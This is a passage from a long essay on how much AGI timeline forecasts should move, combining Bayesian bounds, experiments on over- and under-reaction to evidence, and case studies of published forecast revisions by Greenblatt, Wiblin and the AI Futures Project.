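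Kwa answered that his conclusion doesn't require evenly spread evidence. Stock prices are prone to sudden large moves, but the S&P 500 often changes by 1% in a week, and changes of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade. The comparison is imperfect because a stock index, unlike a forecast, never has to settle at 0% or 100%. But it shows that occasional big shocks are compatible with many small changes.

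The two then talked and published a joint position. Some models imply a change of at least a point in most weeks. Models with steady small news usually do, even if ten-point events are mixed in, provided those events account for less than half of the total variance. They agreed that Chan's example, with no evidence until the end, almost never describes a sufficiently smart forecaster. Kwa thought people can reasonably make many small updates about AI. Chan was unsure that most people should, but found it plausible for someone who learns a lot about AI in an average week. They advised thinking about the question itself rather than trying to make a one-point update every week, because fixating on individual news articles is a bad way to forecast.

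Kwa's argument seems stronger for people who follow AI closely. If a forecaster's weekly changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the size in the table row where a surprise arrival uses 90% of the budget, about a third of them will be larger than a point. Chan's doubts apply more to everyone else. Someone who has learned nothing about AI since last week has no reason to change their forecast, except to lower it slightly as the deadline gets closer.

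### One volatile forecast proves little

Expected movement is an average over everything that might happen, so a single forecast can move much more or much less. A formula from Augenblick and Rabin shows that a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.5. That is 12 times the expected 0.21, and reaching it would take about 28 swings of 30 points each. The true cutoff is probably lower, because the formula allows for the worst possible pattern of evidence. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the formula gives a cutoff of 2.69, while their simulations suggest about 1.31.

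Repeated swings between extremes are easier to judge. *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt's lecture notes on forecasting, bounds how often a rational probability can cross from one level to another. By the 1/*x* bound, each crossing from 20% to 80% or back has at most a 1 in 4 chance, so ten in a row have a probability below one in a million. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 80%, back to 20% and up to 80% again has made three crossings, which should happen at most 1 time in 64, though her movement is only about 1.1.

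Too little movement in a single forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake. A commenter on *is metaculus slow to update* gives the example of a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a zero within ten days. If no zero comes up, the probability falls from 65% to 0% with a total movement of only 0.05, against an expected 0.23, even though every forecast along the way was correct. Similarly, a forecaster whose AGI timeline hardly changes for years may be stubborn or may expect little warning before AGI arrives.

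It takes many questions to tell a moderate excess from luck. Suppose a rational forecaster starts every question at 30% and learns each answer all at once. Her movement is 0.09 when the answer is no and 0.49 when it is yes. With that much variation, an excess of 20% would stand out clearly only after about 75 unrelated questions. An AGI forecaster doesn't have that many unrelated questions, since her questions about 2030, 2035 and 2040 depend on nearly the same evidence, and none of them has resolved.

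Forecasters also usually give timelines as dates, to which *p*(1 − *p*) doesn't apply. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected total of squared changes in an expected date should equal the date's variance, so a forecaster has to say how uncertain she is before anyone can judge her changes. For the forecaster who always expects AGI in 20 years, the standard deviation is also 20 years, so the expected total is 400 squared years. About 95% of that comes from the change when AGI arrives, and the rest comes from the expected date slipping by a year each year until then.

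### Calibrated but too jumpy

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But she can be well calibrated and still move too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. Suppose she starts at 50% and gets a signal every month that is right 75% of the time. She will say 75% or 25% each month, and she will be perfectly calibrated, because the outcome she favors happens 75% of the time. But she never becomes more certain as the signals accumulate. By her third report she will on average have used up the budget of 0.25, and she will go on switching for as long as the signals come. We could detect this problem by adding up her movement, but not by checking her calibration.

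### Rethinking old evidence

The theory assumes a forecaster who has already worked out everything her evidence implies. Nobody has done that for AGI, so real forecasts also move when people think. One reader of Kwa's argument noticed that his own probability of catastrophe often moved by five points within one to three weeks, mainly because he was rethinking the question rather than learning new facts. He calculated that a forecast that starts at 50% and resolves in ten years should take about 100 steps of that size, or ten a year, and concluded that he was updating too much. He was told that this was true to some degree, but that a single AI release can justify several updates, because benchmark scores, public use and safety research follow one another over months.

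Rethinking can be a good reason to exceed the budget. Suppose a forecaster answers 10% to the 2030 question, realizes a month later that her evidence supported 30% all along, and reasons perfectly from then on. Her budget at 10% was 0.09. The correction adds 0.04 of movement, and she should expect another 0.21 by the time the question resolves. Her expected total is therefore 0.25, nearly three times her budget.

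Moods are a worse reason. If they shift each report at random by a typical amount σ, they add about 2σ² to the movement per report. Shifts of just two percentage points would add 0.038 over 48 monthly reports, which is 18% of the 0.21. Weekly reports over the same period would raise that to about 80%. A forecaster who reports often therefore needs to keep this noise very small, or much of her apparent response to news will only reflect her mood that day.

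### Why small steps go with accuracy

Updating rarely is consistent with the budget. If the forecaster at 30% looks at the evidence only every six months, her expected total movement is still 0.21, and each change will typically be 16 points. But her answer will be out of date between updates, and data from real forecasters suggest that this matters.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who answered up to 481 questions about world politics in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. It sorted the forecasters by how often they updated and how far they moved each time, then measured their accuracy on other questions. The data overlap with the volunteers' forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin used, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The table gives Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.5.

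| | Infrequent updates | Frequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| Large steps | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small steps | 0.394 | 0.292 |

The two habits seem to help for different reasons. People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecast on a question, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters, who also read more news, started out no more accurate than others but were much more accurate by their last forecast. Re-entering the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy, so logging in often did not help by itself.

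Forecasters would not become more accurate just by shrinking their updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final scores got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%. Small updates are mostly a sign of a good starting point. An hour of training that taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past made their updates 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate.

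Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test. Forecasters who took small steps moved by close to the right amount, with an average excess of 0.006 per question, while those who took large steps had an excess of 0.074. Yet the forecasters who moved too much would have done slightly better with larger updates, probably because their first forecasts were poor. Like the forecaster who went from 10% to 30%, they had errors to correct, and each correction raised their movement even though it brought them closer to the truth.

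Kwa said he had heard from Chan that superforecasters typically make updates of 1% to 2% every week. The superforecasters here made larger, less frequent updates. They made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 for the main group, and changed their answers by 11 points at a time, compared with 20. The average question lasted 110 days, so they made roughly one change every three or four weeks. But a question that lasts four years spreads the same expected total of squared changes over 13 times as long, so updates made at the same intervals would be about 3.6 times smaller, or about three points instead of 11.

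That conversion assumes that evidence about AGI arrives as steadily as political news does. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to fields where large shifts are common, such as clinical drug trials, which release data in a few very informative batches. The advantage of small steps was also clearest on questions with a deadline where the event didn't happen in time. It was weaker on the remaining questions, where it could have been due to chance, and the 2030 question will belong to that group if AGI does arrive by then.

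## Do people react too much or too little to streams of weak evidence?

Volunteers who forecast world politics changed their answers about 20% too much, according to the movement test, but the test can't distinguish the news they overrated from the news they underrated. Laboratory experiments can make that distinction because the experimenter creates the evidence and knows how much each piece should change a rational person's estimate.

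For decades, most of these experiments found that people adjust their beliefs too little. In the standard design, someone sees a single draw from one of two containers and estimates how likely each container is to be the source. But most AI results are weaker evidence than those draws. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports that no experiment of this kind in a 2019 survey of the field used a draw with a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

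### Weak cards and strong cards

Augenblick and colleagues tested the missing range in an online experiment with 500 people. They described two decks of cards, one with more spades and one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participants gave the probability that it had picked each deck. Better answers raised their chance of a large bonus. The experimenters varied the likelihood ratio of a card from 1.02 to 20 by changing the mix of suits.

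Nearly everyone adjusted their estimates in the right direction. On average they adjusted more for stronger cards, but the increase was too small. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were (over-inference) and the strongest as only about two thirds as strong as they were (under-inference). The switch from over-inference to under-inference came when 64% of the cards in the favored deck shared the suit of the card drawn, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, or 0.8 bits.

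Another 500 people did a similar task in which the two kinds of deck were not always equally likely at the start. The table gives the results as likelihood ratios. The last column shows the evidence people acted on divided by the correct amount, both in bits.

| Correct likelihood ratio | Ratio people acted on | Weight on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.15 | 2.8 |
| 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.2 |
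| 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| 5.8 | 3.8 | 0.76 |

When the two decks were identical and the card carried no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. This suggests that the apparent over-inference from weak cards wasn't just a dislike of answering "50%".

Augenblick and colleagues favor the explanation that people can easily tell which way evidence points but not how strong it is. Someone who knows only that the news is good will change their estimate by a middling amount, which is too much if the news is weak and too little if it is strong. Most people have a rough idea of the strength, but they know it is rough, so they adjust it toward the strength they consider typical. In line with this, the error was larger among people who scored worse on a short reasoning test, had done fewer rounds, or were less certain of their answers.

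If that explanation is right, the crossover at 1.8 should shift from one setting to another, because what counts as typical depends on the setting. A third experiment supports this. It compared 500 basketball fans' estimates of a team's chance of winning, given after each made or missed shot, with those of a calculator built on data from past games. A basket is weak evidence in the first quarter and much stronger evidence near the end of the game. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it. The curve fitted to their answers crosses over at a ratio of only about 1.24.

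### The same pattern with real money

Betfair's prices did well on the movement test overall. Augenblick and colleagues used largely the same data, about 260,000 events in five sports, and divided each game into 24 periods. In every sport, prices moved too much early in the game, when a score is weak evidence about the winner. Later they mostly moved too little. The good overall score therefore came partly from these errors offsetting each other.

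The study also covered options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1996 to 2018. Option prices imply probabilities for the index's level on a fixed date. Until about ten trading days before that date, these probabilities moved more than uncertainty fell. In the earlier weeks, the probabilities kept moving back and forth even though uncertainty hardly fell.

The market evidence is less direct than the laboratory evidence. Nobody can observe the strength of each day's financial news, so the analysis uses the time left as a proxy. Other biases can also produce excess movement. But the same pattern appeared among people with much more at stake than a small bonus.

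### Hearing from one source four times

In the card tasks, each answer concerned one new piece of evidence. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people discount information they have already heard. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, produced independent estimates of equal quality, so the best answer was their average.

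One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D, which were reported by "intermediaries". Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages. In one problem, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who simply averages those numbers gets 9.88, because A's high estimate is included in all four.

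The neglect measure is the fraction of the distance from the correct answer to the naive one that a person travels:

neglect = (answer − correct answer) / (naive answer − correct answer)

Neglect is 0 for someone who removes the overlap completely and 1 for someone who fully double-counts it. In this problem, people who saw overlapping messages gave a median answer of 9.1, which is a neglect of 0.64.

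Over ten problems, the median neglect was 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 with independent ones. Everyone had first passed a quiz on how the messages worked, which included computing some of them. Tripling the pay made another 94 people spend longer on the problems, but their medians were almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.02. Most participants came close to either correcting fully for the overlap or taking the four messages at face value.

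The size of the error is less certain than its existence. Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix reports a repeat of the overlapping task in which 46 people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting. Their median was only 0.24. Reading time may not explain the low median, because people in that group who read for longer did not do significantly better. In a version that also gave participants a prior probability distribution, the median was 0.39.

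### What reduced double-counting

With only two computers and one intermediary, the median neglect fell to zero, but this case was easy because the intermediary's message was itself the correct answer. When Enke and Zimmermann kept the two computers but used three intermediaries, who repeated and recombined the same two estimates, the median rose to 0.25, even though the arithmetic was no harder. The extra messages alone made people worse at noticing the overlap.

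Drawing attention to the overlap helped most. When each participant switched between independent and overlapping problems, and the instructions told them to watch which kind they had, the median on the overlapping problems fell to 0.02. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do had a similar effect. Most participants could therefore do the calculation once they saw that it was needed.

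Feedback didn't help much. In an experimental market, traders with overlapping messages learned the true value after each round and could see everyone else's bids, but their median neglect was still 0.69. Prices were too high when the shared source was too optimistic and too low when it was too pessimistic. Learning is hard partly because double-counting sometimes gives a better answer by luck. The container in the example actually held 10 items, so the naive estimate of 9.88 was closer than the correct estimate of 7.75.

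Another extension used real newspaper reports about German economic growth. A research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, so the two forecasts overlapped. Readers' estimates again suggested that they neglected the overlap.

### Missing that two signs are strong together

People can also react too little to several pieces of evidence that really are independent. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and two conditionally independent signs of it each have a likelihood ratio of 10. Either sign alone raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9%. Both together raise the odds to 100:99, or about 50%, and a third sign of the same strength would raise the probability to 91%.

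In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) gave students in Britain and the United States a harder version. A very small proportion of newborns have a genetic trait. Of those who test positive on test A, 70% have it, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% have it. The students were asked how likely a newborn is to have the trait if both tests are positive. If "very small" means 1%, the answer is 98.3%. Only 3% of the 93 students gave an answer that could be called correct. In two variants, with 91 and 97 students, the share was 1%.

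Most of the students used a simple formula. Some averaged the two percentages to get 45%, some took the larger one, and some multiplied them to get 14%. Only about a fifth gave an answer above 70%, although a second positive test should raise the probability. The students had no reason to assume that the tests overlapped, because they were told in plain words that the tests were conditionally independent.

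These signals are weak only in that each can leave the trait unlikely. With a 1% prior, their likelihood ratios are about 231 and 25, far higher than for any AI result discussed so far. The survey also didn't pay for accuracy, and Piccione and Rubinstein stress that they weren't trying to measure how common each formula is in the population. But the card experiments, which did reward accuracy, had a similar result. Participants reacted less to three cards than to a single card as strong as the three combined. The reduction was about the same for weak and strong cards, so it is separate from over-inference.

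Averaging may explain both this error and double-counting. It is the right way to combine independent estimates of a quantity, but it fails if the estimates share a source, as in the container problem. It also fails when two probabilities come from independent evidence, because their average can never exceed the larger one, even when the combined evidence justifies it. In Piccione and Rubinstein's model society, each newcomer gets a private signal, hears one other person's opinion, and averages the two. If the private signals are right two thirds of the time, opinions settle between 33% and 67%, and the society's members never become sure of the truth, however many people join.

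### When does each error appear?

Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, offer a more general account. In their model, the strength of a signal depends on several features. People start from the strength they expect from experience and adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to it. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern in the card experiments, where people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. But neglecting several features can make people overreact to both, because insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another. They report experiments that support the model.

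A made-up example shows how someone might overreact to both small and large benchmark gains. Suppose the strength of the evidence from a record score is proportional to the size of the gain times the share of it that carries over to real work. A forecaster looks closely at the size but always assumes that half carries over. On a benchmark where the true share is 20%, she will give every gain 2.5 times too much weight.

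How people react also depends on what they are asked. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) gave participants the same information for two tasks. Participants reacted too little when inferring the hidden state behind the signals, and too much when forecasting future outcomes. An earlier abstract by Bastianello and Imas connects the two tasks by relating signal strength to the forecast horizon and the persistence of the series. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) also predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, which fairly describes AI news.

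### What this suggests about following AI news

None of these experiments concerned AI timelines, so applying them to someone who reads AI news every day is an inference. The simplest prediction is that she will change her estimate too much after each minor item. If she puts the 2030 question at 30%, an item with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 should take her to 31%. If she gave it the weight that people gave to equally weak cards, she would go to 33%. If the items that raise her estimate balance those that lower it, these errors will mostly cancel in her final answer. But movement depends on the square of each change, so it will be about eight times what the evidence justifies.

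AI news is not balanced, though, and several outlets often report the same success. Suppose a forecaster gives the short model a 25% chance, then reads 20 favorable items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.05 when taken alone.

| How she treats the 20 items | Combined ratio | Probability of the short model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, if they are 20 independent results | 2.65 | 47% |
| Correctly, if they are five independent results reported four times each | 1.28 | 30% |
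| As 20 independent results, each with a ratio of 1.15 | 16 | 85% |
| By averaging the probabilities that each item alone would justify | 1.05 | 26% |

The third row combines over-inference with complete double-counting. No experiment has tested the two together, so the 85% only illustrates how far they could move her estimate. The last row is closer to what might happen if she ignored the news all year and then read a summary. She might decide that each item is weak evidence and overlook how strong 20 independent items would be together. Two people with the same evidence could therefore make opposite mistakes just because one follows the news daily and the other doesn't.

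A daily reader would also probably react too little to the rare result that strongly favors one of the two models. A likelihood ratio of 5.8 should raise her probability for the short model from 25% to 66%, but if she underweighted it as people did in the card experiment, she would reach only 56%. She might react about right to a result worth one bit, as the Olympiad gold was on Christiano's numbers, because that is close to the strength at which people in the card experiment switched from overreacting to underreacting.

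The study by Fan and colleagues suggests she also risks being too slow to change her mind about which model is right but too quick to change her date for AGI. She can check for this because her confidence in each model largely determines her date. With the figures used for the 2030 question, raising her probability for the short model from 25% to 30% should raise her probability of AGI by 2030 only from 20% to 23%.

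These predictions might fail for several reasons. The card experiments required an answer after every card, whereas a reader can skip or forget a minor item, and Good thought that a likelihood ratio below about 1.12 was too small for intuition to detect. The reader may also be unsure which way an item points, for example when a system reaches a milestone later than the short model predicted. Augenblick and colleagues expect people to underreact in such cases. Someone who has spent years estimating likelihood ratios may do better than students and online volunteers, although the bettors and option traders had plenty of practice too.

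That readers will double-count is probably the safest of these predictions, since AI news has the features that made double-counting worse in the laboratory. There are many messages, and few explain what they have in common. Unlike the participants, readers also aren't told how the stories were produced. If the laboratory results carry over, readers would gain more from finding out which stories come from the same announcement or training method than from calculating more carefully with the headlines alone.

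## How have published timelines moved, and was the movement justified?

Unlike in a laboratory experiment, nobody knows how far each piece of evidence should have moved an AGI forecast, and most of the forecast questions haven't been resolved. But some forecasters publish their reasons along with their numbers, so an outsider can check whether a change was a plausible size and how much of it came from new facts.

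### Greenblatt's near-doubling

In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. His essay for Redwood Research put it at "a bit below 30%", up from about 15%. A rise from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by 2.4, which is equivalent to 1.3 bits of evidence. Its movement, the squared change in probability, is 0.15² = 0.0225. A forecast that starts at 15% has an expected total movement of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so this one revision was about 18% of the movement he should have expected over the question's whole life.

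Those figures are slightly too high because they compare two different milestones, which a footnote distinguishes. The 30% is for "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers and programmers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Full automation is a stricter milestone, at which firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%. Greenblatt gave full automation "perhaps 26%", up from 15%, so the like-for-like change is 11 points, which is 1.0 bit and 9.5% of the budget.

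Neither version of the change is suspiciously large. By the 1/*x* bound, he could have given up to a 58% chance, without contradicting himself, that his estimate would reach 26% at some point. If evidence arrived evenly over the 35 months from February 2026 to the end of 2028, his estimate would typically change by 6 points a month, and he made most of the actual change in February.

The evidence came in two rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above his expectations, but he didn't think this was much of an update by itself, since some models will always beat a forecast. Then Opus 4.6, and probably the next versions of Codex, beat the expectations he had already raised. The chain rule requires judging the second round against these revised expectations.

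A forecaster can be right to react little to one surprise and much more to the next, even though this may look like delay. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that AI has entered a faster phase, and each of two surprises is three times as probable if it has. The first surprise raises her probability from 5% to 14%, and the second raises it to 32%. The second moves her probability more than twice as far, although both are equally strong evidence.

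Greenblatt had also seen AI complete very large software projects, expected developers to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and thought that better scaffolding (the software that organizes an AI system's work) would bring further gains. Several of these reasons overlap, because the projects and the scaffolding results came from the same few models that had surprised him. A total of about one bit for all this evidence is moderate. He also warned against double counting the boost that more useful AI gives to AI research, because his earlier forecasts already assumed it.

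He also listed evidence on the other side, including the slow improvement in AI's judgement. He considered whether AI looked weak on METR's tasks only because of poor scaffolding, and concluded that real limits on ability explained most of the gap. When he tried to automate research projects, the systems did "a lot of stupid stuff". Little current AI research consists of the easily checked work they excel at.

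Greenblatt had expected progress on time horizons to speed up at some point, and on easily checked tasks it did so somewhat earlier than his median date. He added in a footnote that his timelines would have shortened even if the speedup had come exactly on that date. This can be consistent with conservation of expected evidence, provided that a long delay would have lengthened his timelines. They were long partly because many things might go very slowly, so learning that one of them hadn't would rule out some of the slowest futures.

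The weakest part of the record is that the numbers were unsettled. Greenblatt called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", and in the week before publishing he had moved a moderate amount toward *longer* timelines just by thinking. An 11-point change is not much bigger than that kind of shift. The published reasoning looks sound, and nothing in it suggests a large overreaction. It is harder to say whether 15% had been too low all along. In August 2025 Greenblatt had looked for very large jumps in that year's progress and found none, so a low number was at least consistent with what he had seen.

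### Five reasons for sooner and one for later

Early in 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, published an explanation of why experts' AGI timelines had lengthened during 2025. By the time it came out, timelines were shortening again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded on July 3, he sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him.

Five developments pointed to AGI arriving sooner. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year before he would have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up the company's research. Its Mythos model brought six months' worth of progress in three months. Long chains of reasoning also cost less than he had thought. However, AI remained bad at messy real-world work, which pointed to a later arrival. A mathematical discovery by an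 OpenAI model was ambiguous, and METR's time horizons had grown about as fast as he expected, so he counted neither. On balance, his timeline shortened by about one year.

Counting this evidence as five against one would be misleading because three of the five have a common cause. Agents that can program explain much of the revenue and the speed-up at Anthropic. Wiblin also gave a reason to discount the Mythos jump. Anthropic's progress returned to its normal pace over the next two months, which fits a one-off gain from training a much larger model better than it fits a permanent acceleration.

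The evidence for later dates is more independent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI systems in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both opened and more or less functioned. But the café's AI ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. These are two small businesses in expensive cities, and most new cafés run by people also fail. Wiblin thought AI was improving at such work, but he had no test that could show whether the gap between messy and tidy work was growing or shrinking.

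One of his five updates was a reversal. In January he had argued that more than half of 2025's gains might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question, which would eventually become too expensive. A later analysis found that the cost of using models for METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, so he withdrew much of the argument. Reversals like this move the forecast and then return it close to where it started, but keeping the original argument despite the new evidence would have been worse.

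Wiblin's review has an advantage over most commentary because he stated in advance what would change his mind. He said a shop that made a profit would be a big update toward AGI, and another speed-up in Anthropic's next release would be "a big deal". A one-year change in timelines is modest for a year like this, and he thought it typical of the people he reads. But if they all read the same news, their agreement adds little evidence that one year was right.

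### What moved the AI 2027 team's dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough old forecasts to separate the effect of new facts from that of new methods. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median AGI dates as far back as 2018. The table gives the recent ones. The April 2026 dates are calculated from the project's statement that both medians moved about a year and a half earlier.

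| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: a new model's output |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down |
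| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a second model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished second model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | Mid 2029 | Mid 2033 | Faster progress in AI coding |

Newspapers made the 2025 change look bigger than it was. The scenario was set in 2027 because the group thought that was the single most likely year, but their medians were already later. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median, or with the output of a model set to median inputs. Some also mistook the model's default display, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view.

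Kokotajlo's median still slipped by about three and a half years in twelve months. With a constant chance of arrival, the passage of time accounts for only one year of that. Some of the rest reflected evidence, because events were running behind the scenario. Lifland's changes came mostly from building and correcting models. A better model can show what old evidence already implied, but then the change corrects an earlier mistake and doesn't reflect new developments in AI.

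In April 2026, however, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid 2030. Most of Kokotajlo's shift came from two changed inputs. He cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

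A rough calculation shows how much each one contributed. In January 2026, late 2029 was about 47 months away, which is enough time for 8.5 doublings at 5.5 months each. At four months each, the same doublings take 34 months, or 13 months less. The lower requirement removes about 6 more months, as calculated earlier. The total of 19 months is close to the actual change, although the project's real model is more complicated than a steady exponential.

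Some of those 13 months came from METR's enlarged set of tasks rather than from AI improving faster than expected. The enlarged set had shortened the measured doubling time for the same AI systems. Better measurement is a legitimate reason to change a forecast, but it changes the estimate of past growth and doesn't mean that growth has sped up. The new systems also mattered, because they continued the faster trend. Opus 4.6 entered the forecast twice, as a point on that trend and as Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the requirement. This isn't necessarily double counting, because the trend and the requirement are separate parts of the forecast, but if the model happened to be unusually good at METR's kind of task, both inputs would be wrong in the same direction.

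The group's comparison of actual progress with its own scenario is also sensitive to method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75% in February.

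The August update hardly moved the dates, but it changed what the group was forecasting. The group decided to assume that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible, which not all of its members had assumed before. Excluding possible government slowdowns should make a forecast earlier, if anything, so a small shift toward earlier dates that month is hardly evidence that AGI will arrive sooner.

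The squared changes in Kokotajlo's forecasts between January 2025 and April 2026 add up to about 6 squared years. The expected total by the time AGI arrives equals the variance of the initial forecast, which is 25 squared years for a forecaster who starts with a standard deviation of five years. This rule applies to means, not medians, but there is no sign that the forecasts moved far more than they should have.

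Lifland's older forecasts are better evidence of slow updating. His median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. His probability of arrival by 2036 rose from a little over 10% in 2021, for transformative AI, to about 20% in July 2022 and more than 50% by the end of 2024, both for AGI. If the two definitions are close enough to compare, he should have thought in 2021 that his probability had at most about a one in five chance of ever rising that far. He has said that he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and that in 2021 he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward them. The repeated moves could have been bad luck, but his own account makes slow updating more likely.

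### November's jump

The largest change came in November 2026, mostly because of one report. A small team from METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

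All of the project's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose on its own over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the median forecast from Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, was the end of 2028. The group's probabilities of AGI before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%, and the top of that range implies a median in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was also 2027 in January 2025, then moved more than three years later before coming back.

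Even his version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Observing an event that had a 4% chance can rationally multiply a probability by as much as 25, so a huge change could be justified, but only if the speed-up happened, which is far from certain. METR would not be surprised by a true overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative.

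Suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 50% of the time if the true AI-driven speed-up were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. A forecaster who initially gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 should then raise it to 17%. If the false alarm rate were 2% instead of 10%, she should raise it to 51%. These error rates are invented, but they show how much her conclusion depends on the quality of one measurement. One of the project's methods keeps only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, which comes close to assuming that a false alarm is impossible. That method gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

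Lifland and colleagues also used simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One of them assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date by the end of 2027, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop. But METR's estimate and another input, a graph of how much research work AI has automated, both describe Anthropic, and a third method relies on staff's own reports of how much AI helps them. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, several of these dates would all be too early.

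Two responses that month disagreed about what mistake people were making. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that people were updating too quickly. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, and mainly objected to what people inferred from them. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research, but doubt that this would quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because progress elsewhere may depend on data that companies can collect only slowly. METR studied research at an AI company, so its report provides little evidence about whether one would quickly lead to the other. METR had also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation for the acceleration, but Tadepalli thought that more computing power for experiments might explain part of it.

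In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the changes were in the right direction, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but he also thought many of them were correcting an earlier mistake, and asked what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to say. Under conservation of expected evidence, someone who had given such a report a 70% chance could multiply her probability of AGI by 2030 by at most 1.43 after seeing it. If she doubled that probability anyway, either she hadn't really expected the report or her earlier number was too low.

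Both complaints can be right, because they apply to different steps. For automating AI research, there is a good case that people had been slow to update. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, since things they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Yet in April the AI Futures Project was still giving such predictions little weight. For AGI itself, Tadepalli's objection is strong. A 65% probability of AGI before 2028 requires AI to move quickly from automating research to automating everything else, and METR's report contains almost no evidence about that step.

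These forecasts will resolve soon. Suppose one person gives AGI before 2028 a 50% chance and a skeptic gives it 5%. If AGI arrives before then, that is 3.3 bits of evidence in favor of the first person. If it doesn't, that is 0.9 bits in favor of the skeptic, though many people will treat it as stronger evidence than that.

### Metaculus and the search for momentum

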